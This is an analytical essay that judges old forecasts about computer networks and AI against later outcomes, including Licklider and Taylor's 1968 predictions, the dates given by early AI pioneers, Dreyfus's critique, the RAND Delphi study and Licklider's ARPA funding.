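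Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems of agents are a foreseeable path to AGI because no single model leads on every benchmark. They concede that there is no theoretical proof that such systems are better overall. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) describes AGI as an "archipelago of experts", a collection of specialised abilities with no unifying principle, and argues that human experts work in much the same way.

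The comparisons at matched budgets are the strongest evidence against a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues chose financial analysis as their example, which is where Kim, Gu and colleagues found by far the largest gain from teams. On most other tasks, teams did only slightly better than single agents or did worse. Tomašev and colleagues also relied on single agents being weak, reporting in December 2025 that most models could manage software tasks of less than three hours. A year later, agents often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more, so a team has less to add. The researchers count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are more likely to share aims, but they are also likely to share mistakes.

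These objections are more about whether teams of agents are efficient than whether a patchwork of them could appear. Businesses may connect specialised agents because each is cheap or has access to different data, even if one strong model would do better. The warning about safeguards is therefore sensible, although there is little evidence yet that a network will reach general intelligence before a single model does.

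| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Did other specialists expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfridge: layers of weighted feature detectors will learn to recognise patterns | Mechanism | Hit | Some |
| Selfridge: nearly independent modules will be easier to improve than parts that all interact | Mechanism | Partial hit, true of ordinary software but not of training | Yes, many engineers |
| Selfridge, in 2006: people will educate programs, and programs will teach each other | Mechanism | Hit | Some |
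| Minsky: large systems will form specialised clumps with few connections | Mechanism | Partial hit, since specialisation arises inside densely connected networks | Some |
| Minsky: interference will get worse as a single network grows | Mechanism | Miss | Some, though neural-network researchers disagreed |
| Minsky: networks will be very hard to train for step-by-step tasks | Capability | Partial hit, until models learned to write out their steps | Some |
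| Minsky: people will not be able to explain what weights mean | Mechanism | Hit | Some |
| Minsky: large networks will tend to become unable to reason | Capability | Miss | Some |
| Vinge: networks and their users may "wake up" | Capability | Unscorable, since he called it only possible | Few |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Date | Unscorable until 2030 | Some |
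| Vinge: amplifying people will be easier than building AI | Mechanism | Miss | Some |
| Vinge: a strongly superhuman mind will probably be a society of mind | Mechanism | Unscorable, since none exists | Few |
| Tomašev and colleagues: general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents | Mechanism | Unscorable, since they call it only possible | Some, including Drexler |

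## Did computer networks bring people together?

Most of the writers who expected computer networks to spread also expected them to change how people lived. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who ran the ARPA office then planning a network of 14 computers, published the fullest such forecast in April 1968. Their article, *The Computer as a Communication Device* (reprinted in Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam*, 1990), opens by predicting that in a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face.

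### Better than face to face?

Licklider and Taylor defined communication as "cooperative modeling". Each person at a meeting has a mental model of the subject, and people communicate by comparing their models and bringing them closer together. Because they can't see one another's mental models, they sketch diagrams or write outlines that everyone can look at. Licklider and Taylor suspected that meetings worked better than conference calls more because people could see these sketches and outlines than because they could see one another's faces. A computer could display a much richer model, which everyone could explore and change.

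Licklider and Taylor's evidence was a progress review held by Engelbart's group, whose members sat around six screens. Anyone could move a pointer with a mouse, and speakers called up the files behind their outlines. Licklider and Taylor thought the group did in two days what might normally take a week. But nobody held the same meeting without the computer for comparison. The participants also had the benefit of being in one room, so the meeting could not show that people thousands of miles apart would do as well.

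Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav compared video calls with face-to-face meetings among 1,490 employees of a telecommunications infrastructure company at five sites in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. They paired people at random, either face to face or by video, and asked each pair to invent products and choose one to submit. According to Nature Asia, the face-to-face pairs had more ideas, and more creative ones, but the video pairs were no worse at choosing which to submit. In related laboratory experiments, people on video spent more time looking at their partner and less time looking around the room, and Brucks and Levav think this narrowed their thinking. Brucks does not expect practice to remove the disadvantage, according to CORDIS's *Do virtual meetings kill creativity*.

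*Getting with the times*, a review of research on group decisions, reports that groups that type to one another produce more ideas than groups that meet in person, because nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. But it also cites meta-analyses in which virtual teams generally did worse than face-to-face ones, particularly at making decisions.

The best medium therefore depends on the task, and Licklider and Taylor were partly right. Typing and shared documents, which are closer to their proposal than video calls are, help with some kinds of work. But Licklider and Taylor were wrong about the date, because most office workers did not hold meetings by computer until the 2020 pandemic. They may also have undervalued physical presence. *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction* describes an experiment in which people felt most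 strongly that they were together when they met in person and least strongly on video.

### Scientists who work far apart

Licklider and Taylor especially wanted to help scientists. They argued that only a few people can contribute to any given hard problem, and that those people rarely work well in one organisation. If they stay apart, "it may take a year to do a week's communicating". A network would let them work closely without moving.

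*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022) compares local and distant teams by a measure of how far each paper displaced earlier work:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the work it built on, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the earlier work. If 6 later papers cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only the earlier work, D is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. The researchers called a paper disruptive if D was above zero.

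As the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of papers that were disruptive fell from 28 to 22 per cent, and that of patents from 67 to 55 per cent. The data cover about 14 million papers and 3 million patents, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the researchers did not assign scientists to teams, and distant colleagues may choose safer projects that are easier to divide.

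Licklider and Taylor were comparing distant partnerships with no partnership, rather than with local ones, because they thought the best people would not settle in one place. A distant team can be less original than a local one and still produce something its members could not have produced separately. Teams whose members were farther apart also received more citations, so their work was useful to others even when it did less to displace earlier work.

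### Trips, letters and friends

Licklider and Taylor thought people would "seldom make a purely business trip". They calculated that a computer link between Boston and Washington would cost $16 an hour. A day trip would cost $64 in fares plus four hours of travel, valued at $16 each, so eight hours in Washington would also cost $16 an hour. They expected computing to get much cheaper, which would favour the link. Today a video call costs almost nothing, yet companies worldwide still spend well over a trillion dollars a year on business travel. People evidently travel for reasons other than exchanging information, such as judging a stranger or showing a client that they care.

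Licklider and Taylor were more accurate about letters and telegrams, which they expected people to stop sending. Western Union sent its last telegram in 2006, and Americans now send less than half as much first-class mail as they did in 2001. People still telephone, though many prefer to send messages.

The best social forecast in "The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968) was that online groups would be "communities not of common location, but of common interest". Few people had seen such a community at the time. Patients with rare diseases, volunteer programmers and fans of obscure music have since formed thousands of them.

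Licklider and Taylor then concluded that life would be happier online, because people would choose companions by shared interests and goals instead of by "accidents of proximity". The evidence for this is much weaker. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey, published in November 2026, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Respondents generally said their in-person friendships were their strongest. Those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, but the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Loneliness was also more common among those who often talked online to strangers or online-only friends.

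The survey cannot show whether online habits cause loneliness, because lonely people may simply look for company online. Home safety, household finances and supportive relationships were more closely linked to young people's well-being than online habits were, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026).

Survey results for older people are also mixed. Gallup found that social media use was associated with modestly higher well-being on several measures across 97 countries, according to The NonProfit Times' *World Health Summit Data Shows Social Media’s Impact On Wellbeing* (2026). But people who spent more than two hours a day on social media reported more negative emotions, according to El Plural's *¿Las redes sociales nos hacen infelices?* (2026).

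Experiments give better evidence of cause. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 1,660 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to leave the site for four weeks. Leaving freed about an hour a day, and those who left spent more time with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In 2020 a larger team ran a similar experiment with about 35,000 people and found smaller gains, of 0.06 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram.

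These effects are small, and the experiments removed one service rather than the whole internet. But they suggest that Facebook made its average user slightly less happy, the opposite of the forecast. Licklider and Taylor may still have been right about people with few compatible neighbours.

### The helpful program as a buffer

Licklider and Taylor expected much of a person's communication to be with programs. Everyone would have an OLIVER, an "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder", named after Oliver Selfridge. It would take notes, hold information about its owner's friends and values, deal with minor matters, and buffer its owner from "the demanding world". AI assistants now do some of this for many people. In the Gallup survey, 68 per cent of respondents had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness,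 though again the cause is unclear.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of such a buffer by removing it. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks, and used software to block more than thirty of these services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical work, not for company.

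Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt better supported, without working noticeably less. About 8 per cent of them wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead of asking AI. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

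Loneliness was still lower two weeks later, but only 442 people answered that survey. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, which could have influenced their answers. Even so, the result exposes a weakness in the idea of OLIVER. Such a program protects people from demands like colleagues' small questions, but those questions also give colleagues a reason to talk.

### A global ethic

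Other writers hoped for moral unity, as Teilhard de Chardin had with his single centre of reflection. By the early 1990s such hopes had reached local newspapers. In a 1994 interview with the *Modesto Bee*, recorded in Elon University's database of internet predictions from those years, the California professor Tom Gentry compared internet users to cells in a growing global brain and predicted that "we’ll develop a global memory, a global ethic".

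The reporter called the idea popular in computing and sociology journals, which is better evidence of how common it was than a single entry. Famous people said similar things. The same year, US Vice President Al Gore told a conference in Buenos Aires that he foresaw a new Athenian age of democracy. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the MIT Media Lab, wrote that digital technology could draw people into greater world harmony.

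Heylighen and Bollen were more careful. They expected the network to help people share knowledge, but were less sure that people would come to share goals and values. They hoped it might encourage ideologies that crossed national and cultural boundaries, and perhaps a universal ethical and political system, but they warned of huge obstacles and thought it impossible to make predictions yet. Their caution was justified, since the ideologies that cross borders online include conspiracy theories and violent extremism as well as human rights campaigns.

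Political division is easier to measure than shared ethics. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used surveys that ask people to rate political parties from 0 to 100. In 1978, Americans rated their own party 27 points above the other on average, and by 2020 the gap was 56 points. But over about four decades, the gap grew in six of the 12 rich countries they studied and shrank in the other six. The internet reached all 12, so it cannot have been enough by itself to divide people, and it did not reliably unite them either.

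Experiments with social media support the same conclusion. In Allcott's 2018 study, people who left Facebook became less polarised on policy issues but knew less about the news. In 2020 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, working with Facebook's owner, Meta, cut the material some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Over three months, they found no measurable change in those users' political attitudes.

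According to Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (2026), 57 per cent of American adults who spend at least five hours a day on social media call democracy the best form of government, compared with 72 or 73 per cent of light users and non-users. This is weak evidence about the effect of social media, because people who are already disaffected may spend more time online.

In 2022 and 2023, majorities in 20 of 27 countries told the Pew Research Center that social media had been good for their democracy (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Majorities in Most Countries Surveyed Say Social Media Is Good for Democracy*). By 2026, opinion in many countries was significantly more negative, and 64 per cent of Americans thought social media was harming their democracy (Fagan 2026, *Americans Are Negative About Social Media’s Impact on Democracy*). These surveys measured public opinion, not social media's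 actual effect on democracy.

Heylighen and Bollen attributed the internet's success partly to its being public and uncontrolled, and governments have since made it less so. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that internet freedom declined for the sixteenth year in a row. Hendrix and Jahangir's *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (2026) reports that only 9.1 per cent of internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free.

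### A privilege or a right?

Licklider and Taylor thought the effect on society would depend mainly on whether being online was "a privilege or a right". If only a favoured group had access, they warned, the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity.

More than nine in ten people in rich countries use the internet, compared with about a quarter in the poorest, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. To find out what people without access miss, the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen compared African towns before and after undersea cables brought fast internet, using nearby places off the cable routes as a control. Employment rose in the connected places, including among less educated people. Access can also become a privilege again, as it did in Iran in 2026, when the government imposed the longest national shutdown that Freedom House has recorded,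 then rebuilt the service so that only a few people could reach global platforms.

Licklider and Taylor wrote that unemployment would disappear forever if the network transformed education and every mind responded, because the whole world would be caught up in "an infinite crescendo of on-line interactive debugging". This claim should be read charitably, since it was plainly a joke about software and its conditions remain unmet.

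### Right about the machine, wrong about its effects

The claim that networks will make people happier is harder to get right, and harder to check, than a claim about what machines will be able to do. One working machine is enough to confirm a capability, but the effect on happiness is an average over billions of lives, compared with a world without networks that nobody can observe.

Licklider and Taylor also generalised from an unusual group. The systems they praised had served about a thousand people, many of them leaders in computing, who shared work and had reasons to cooperate. Billions of people later joined for other purposes, and companies earned money by holding their attention. Governments gained strong reasons to control the network once it reached their whole populations.

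As Licklider and Taylor predicted, networks let people find others who shared their interests, but networks also had the unexpected effect of helping people who share a hatred find each other. Licklider and Taylor considered the contact people would gain, but not the contact people might lose if time with distant friends replaced time with others.

Claims without a name in the table come from Licklider and Taylor.

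| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Did other specialists expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will communicate better through computers than face to face | Capability | Partial hit, for some tasks | Few |
| This will happen "in a few years" | Date | Miss | Few |
| Online communities will form around shared interests | Consequence | Hit | Few |
| People will stop sending letters and telegrams | Consequence | Partial hit, since letters survive | Unclear |
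| People will seldom make telephone calls | Consequence | Partial hit, since many prefer messages | Unclear |
| People will seldom travel purely for business | Consequence | Miss | Unclear |
| Everyone will have a program that handles minor matters | Capability | Partial hit, for some people | Few, including Selfridge |
| Much of people's communication will be with programs | Consequence | Hit | Some |
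| Life will be happier online | Consequence | Partial hit, true of some people at most | Some |
| Unequal access may widen gaps in opportunity | Consequence | Unscorable, since they called it only possible, though the evidence supports the concern | Unclear |
| Unemployment will disappear | Consequence | Unscorable, as a joke with unmet conditions | Few |
| Gentry: internet users will develop a global ethic | Consequence | Unscorable, for want of a deadline | Yes, many in the early 1990s |
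| Heylighen and Bollen: shared ideologies may unite people across borders | Consequence | Unscorable, since they declined to predict it | Yes, many in the early 1990s |

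## Did rival forecasts of the period do better?

While Licklider, Wiener and Good were writing, the founders of AI research predicted dates for thinking machines, a philosopher argued that the founders' methods would fail, and two American research institutes drew up long lists of expected inventions. Many of these forecasts covered the same subjects as the visionaries' own, so they help to show whether the visionaries had more foresight than other informed people.

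### The AI pioneers' dates

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000, a computer with a memory of roughly a billion bits would fool an average questioner 30 per cent of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. He was right about the hardware, since ordinary personal computers had about that much memory in 2000, but a program that could fool people that often took about a quarter of a century longer than he expected. In a 2024 experiment, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time.

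Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write some of the first AI programs, expected faster progress. In a 1957 talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, both about 40 years after Simon's talk.

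Many early researchers cared about chess because they thought that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human thought, according to a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes. Deep Blue was a counterexample, since it could beat Kasparov but do nothing else, so Simon was wrong about the reason for his optimism as well as the date.

In his best-known forecast, from 1960, Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually quote it without the surrounding passage, which applies the economic principle of comparative advantage. If a machine can replace either 50 bookkeepers or two gardeners, an owner with only a few machines will use them for bookkeeping and hire gardeners, even though the machines are better than people at both jobs. Simon therefore expected that in 1980 people would still do work in rough, irregular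 surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some unstructured problem-solving and services that depend on meeting face to face.

He was wrong about what machines could do by 1980 but largely right about which work people would keep longest. Computers took over bookkeeping long before gardening, and AI now writes software while people still drive most diggers. The exception is unstructured problem-solving, which looks much less safe from automation than he thought.

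Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He died in January 2016, before either forecast had come true. The 1967 description fits the AI of 2026 fairly well, but a generation after 1967 would have been the 1990s.

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Darrach's article was about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. He misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and credited the robot with the ability to explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.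 Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach had invented many of the quotations or taken them out of context.

Muehlhauser concludes that the early hype was real but that people often exaggerate it. The Stanford AI project is one sign that it was real. John McCarthy founded the project in 1963 with the goal, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and researchers then became wary of giving dates. Only three of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined were published between 1971 and 1992. Another boom came in the early 1980s, but it mostly concerned expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow task.

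### The doubters

Muehlhauser counts Licklider among the more cautious writers of 1960, since he only repeated the Air Force's estimate of 1980 and said it might be off by centuries. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the mid-1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce, who later dismissed speech recognition too, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Pierce lived until 2002, by which time scanners read print far faster than people, though they used much better computers than the 704.

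Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a more impressive forecast at the same event. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer. Groups of components would perform each function together, and no single component's job would be easy to describe. He thought such a machine would be very hard to invent. In 1963 he added that simulating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future, but he did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two without a breakthrough in brain research.

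Today's neural networks spread their functions over many parts in this way, though they run on digital computers and their development relied little on breakthroughs in brain science. Good also expected intelligence to come from a large neural network, but he expected it by 2000. Shannon predicted the mechanism about as well as Good did, and the pace much more accurately.

Shannon was less unusual than the famous quotations suggest. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. No system had reached that level by 2022, so the largest group was right.

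Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, and some who chose "later still" may have meant "never". The survey came just as enthusiasm was fading, and the same people might have been more hopeful in 1960. Still, the survey is evidence that the researchers who published dates were more optimistic than their colleagues, and Armstrong et al. raise that possibility because of it.

### Why dates go wrong

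Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed the 95 dated forecasts whose overall spread Armstrong and colleagues later reported. They reduced each forecast to one year, usually the middle of any range. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 gave dates about 20 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer ones had the same faults.

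Fifteen failures are a small sample, and they cannot show that the latest forecast is wrong. Someone who says every year that AI is 20 years away will be wrong for a long time and then be right once. The pattern does show that the forecasters were not learning much from evidence.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had predicted a date within five years of their expected death.

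Armstrong and Sotala's most useful idea is to distinguish grind from insight. Managers can often predict how long a project will take if it needs only money and steady work, as shrinking transistors did. Nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. Turing and Good both forecast hardware well but assumed that the necessary ideas would come by the same time.

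### The experts and the outsider

In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, Minsky, McCarthy, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked for ten people to spend two months of the following summer on AI. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

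Armstrong and colleagues studied five famous AI predictions and concluded that the Dartmouth proposal would have looked the most reliable at the time. Its writers had built computers or founded the relevant theory. They broke the problem into parts, proposed simple models of some parts, and knew that a machine could not try every possibility. They had often solved hard problems by starting with a simple model and improving it, and AI looked like another such problem.

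Armstrong and colleagues think the writers confused understanding a concept informally with being able to write it down. There was reason for doubt even in 1955, because Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, and anyone who expected such computers to think had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thought.

The proposal promised only an advance, so a lenient scorer could count it as correct. Machines now do the first three things on the list and help with the fourth, but not in the way the proposal described. Developers achieved this by describing precisely how a machine could learn, without anyone having written down precisely how to understand a sentence.

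Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, had none of these credentials. In 1965 he wrote a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, in which he compared AI to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues call his criticisms "astoundingly prescient". Muehlhauser expected little from the report but was also impressed. Few AI researchers replied to it, and those who did often misrepresented it. Dreyfus's mocking tone probably contributed to this poor reception.

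Several of Dreyfus's criticisms still stand in 2026. He argued that people use context to resolve the many ambiguities in language, and that the programs of his day could not. He also argued that people recognise objects through unconscious processes that they cannot spell out as rules. Both points explain why hand-written rules failed and why learning from examples later succeeded. His claim that people and computers think very differently has held up too. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, yet makes mistakes that no child would make.

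His observation that AI moved in cycles, from early success to grand claims to disappointment, fit the next 25 years well, as funding fell in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s. It fits the period since about 2012 poorly, because progress has continued for longer and gone further than in any earlier boom.

Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of computers. He thought they might already be near those limits, and that people who wanted intelligent machines should consider non-digital ones. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess. Muehlhauser defends him by pointing out that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Armstrong and colleagues stick to what he wrote, which was that researchers could do nothing "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". Their reading is stricter and, on this point, fairer, because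 his advice to look beyond digital machines makes little sense if he was only criticizing the programming methods of the time.

Muehlhauser guesses that in the 1960s he would have believed Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours of study, but sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he made this guess knowing how things turned out. Armstrong and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that a sensible reader in 1965 had good reasons to trust the experts and ignore an outsider, and would have been wrong.

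### Eighty-two experts by post

RAND also tried to forecast systematically. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an experiment with the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion without letting the experts meet, because people in a meeting may follow the most senior or persuasive speaker. Gordon and Helmer sent four rounds of questionnaires, about two months apart, to six panels covering subjects such as science, automation and space. After each round they told the panellists what the group had answered and, where opinions differed, asked for reasons. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 took part, and about half of those worked for RAND or advised it.

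The method produced agreement, but not always by improving anyone's judgement. Gordon and Helmer asked when drugs that change the personality would be in wide use. The median estimate was 2050 when they first asked for dates, 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the last. Between rounds, they had reworded the question to include any non-narcotic drug except alcohol, and the panel's membership had changed slightly.

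They used the answers to describe the world in 1984 and 2000. By 1984, automated libraries would look up and copy material for researchers, machines would translate languages, and there would be a permanent base on the Moon. By 2000, astronauts would have landed on Mars, nuclear fusion would supply power, and automated communication would have led to a universal language. There would also be machines with high IQs, since the panel had been asked about a machine that could read a standard IQ test for itself and score above 150.

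*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a RAND review, found that many of the forecasts had come true, including artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation. It gives examples rather than a score and mostly ignores the predicted dates, which makes the panels look more accurate than they were. Translation software came into everyday use in the 2000s, some 20 years late, and programs became good at IQ tests only in the 2020s. The population forecasts were too low. The experts expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and roughly 8 billion in 2100, a figure the world passed in 2022.

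The automation panel shared Wiener's fears. Almost all its members thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Their middle estimate was that automated offices and services would displace a quarter of the workforce before 1980. That did not happen, so a panel of experts using a careful method made the same mistake about jobs that Wiener had made 14 years earlier.

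The study also contains evidence that Licklider's outlook was unusual. Gordon and Helmer included a "symbiosis of man and machine" and the use of computers as "colleagues" instead of servants among the ideas that had surprised them. By symbiosis the panellists meant a direct electrical link between brain and computer, which the science panel expected around 2020 and the automation panel around 2010. Licklider's version used a screen and a keyboard, needed no surgery, and came much sooner.

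### A hundred very likely innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experienced technologists to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

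The judges rated cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosions for mining among the worst.

Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) examines how confident Kahn and Anthony Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would offer odds of between one to five and five to one, or probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent. Anything on the main list must therefore have seemed more than 83 per cent likely to them, yet fewer than half of those items happened, which shows severe overconfidence. It is harder to say whether 45 per cent is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

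Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, transport and defence. He attributes the higher rate to steady trends in the power and price of electronics, which were already visible in 1967. The economist John Kay similarly argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

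Licklider, Engelbart and Good deserve less credit than their accuracy suggests, because they were optimistic about computing, the one field where optimism usually proved right. Forecasters who were just as bold about space or medicine look foolish today, though they may have reasoned equally well.

### Visionaries and rivals compared

Some of the forecasts deal with the same question, so it is possible to set them side by side.

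| Subject | Visionaries | Rivals | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Wiener's friends, 1960: master level in 10 to 25 years | Simon, 1957: world champion within 10 years | Master level in 1983, champion in 1997 |
| Machines as intelligent as people | Good, 1962: far beyond people by 1978 | Michie's survey, 1972: 42% said more than 50 years | Not by 2022 |
| Computers as libraries | Licklider, 1960: by 1970–75 | RAND's science panel, 1964: a central store with wide access, between 1975 and 1983 | Searchable databases for paying subscribers in the 1970s, the web in the 1990s |
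| Jobs | Wiener, around 1950: mass unemployment within 20 years | RAND's automation panel, 1964: a quarter of the workforce displaced before 1980 | Neither |
| How machines will become intelligent | Good, 1965: a very large neural network that learns | Dartmouth proposal, 1955: a precise description of each ability | Large neural networks that learn |

The visionaries predicted dates no better than their rivals did. Good's dates were as wrong as Simon's, and the anonymous computer scientists of 1972 did better than both men. The visionaries' most accurate date, for master-level chess, came from Wiener's friends, while Wiener refused to give a date.

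The visionaries did better than their rivals on mechanisms. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy mostly expected to program intelligence through logic and rules, as they did in their own programs. Good started from the brain, and Licklider started from a record of how he spent his working day. Neither the RAND study nor Kahn and Anthony Wiener's list contains anything comparable to Norbert Wiener's account of a machine that pursues a badly stated goal. Among the rivals, however, Shannon described something close to a neural network, and Dreyfus explained better than any of the visionaries why the popular approach would fail.

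Nobody was consistently good at forecasting consequences. Simon forecast changes in work best, and he had an economic argument about which tasks people would keep, whereas Norbert Wiener and the RAND panel mostly reasoned from what machines could do. The LessWrong post *Futurism's Track Record*, based on reading many old forecasts, reports a similar impression that futurists judged fairly well what would be technically possible, but were too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing social effects or which products people would want. Kay's example is the automated grocery store, which he considered feasible in 1998 but unwanted.

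These comparisons are rough because the forecasts were selected in different ways. People reprint Licklider for what he got right, but they quote Simon and Minsky for their mistakes. Muehlhauser's sample of AI forecasts is narrow, since about 70 per cent of its 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The RAND study and the Hudson Institute list are fairer tests because they were complete before anyone knew which predictions would come true.

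The organised forecasters were also at a disadvantage because they gave dates. Albright's judges could mark an innovation "not yet", which counted against the forecast because its deadline of 2000 had passed, while many of the visionaries' undated claims have had until 2026 to come true. Professional forecasts are often hard to check even when they have dates. When the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 long-range forecasts from 17 documents for Open Philanthropy, it could determine the outcomes of only 435.

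## Did these writers foresee the developments or help to cause them?

Unlike the experts on RAND's panels, who could do little to bring about the inventions they predicted, Licklider had a great deal of influence over whether his predictions came true. In October 1962, two and a half years after publishing *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he took charge of a Pentagon office that could fund the kind of research the article called for. He had written in the article that he hoped "to foster the development" of symbiosis. A self-fulfilling forecast, one that comes true partly because people acted on it, is weaker evidence of foresight than an equally accurate forecast by someone who could not influence the outcome.

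### Licklider's money

Licklider directed the Information Processing Techniques Office, the part of ARPA that paid for computer research. In Aspray and Norberg's *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), he remembered a budget of about $14 million, of which $7 million to $9 million was already going to one contractor, the System Development Corporation. History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office, Begins Funding Research* gives his starting budget as $10 million a year. Either sum was more than all federal spending on computer science research in 1960, which the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts at less than $10 million.

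Licklider's vision clearly changed what the Pentagon funded. He hoped to support about ten laboratories, and thought each would need at least $300,000 to keep going because it had to have a computer and people to run it. The Pentagon wanted better ways to direct its forces, but whenever he spoke there he called his mission "interactive computing", and eventually his superiors did too. He also pressed the System Development Corporation to turn a computer built for air defence into a time-sharing system. Kita found that eight of the first nine organisations he funded worked on time-sharing, although time-sharing did not appear in the 1961 study that led to his office's creation.

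It is harder to say how much the money Licklider gave out changed. The Navy was already paying for time-sharing at MIT, and the Air Force for Engelbart's work. Licklider planned to stay at ARPA for one year and stayed two, which was too short to start and finish anything significant, so he funded existing projects and hurried them along. He later said there was "nothing I can point to with pride and say, 'I did that.'"

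Most computer manufacturers were also working on time-sharing by 1965. According to Kita, the first systems on sale were simpler ones from outside ARPA's programme, whose large systems had many problems. But the National Academies credit research at Project MAC, the MIT laboratory that Licklider launched, with helping to produce the time-shared minicomputers of the 1970s. His funding probably brought time-sharing forward by a few years and made it more ambitious.

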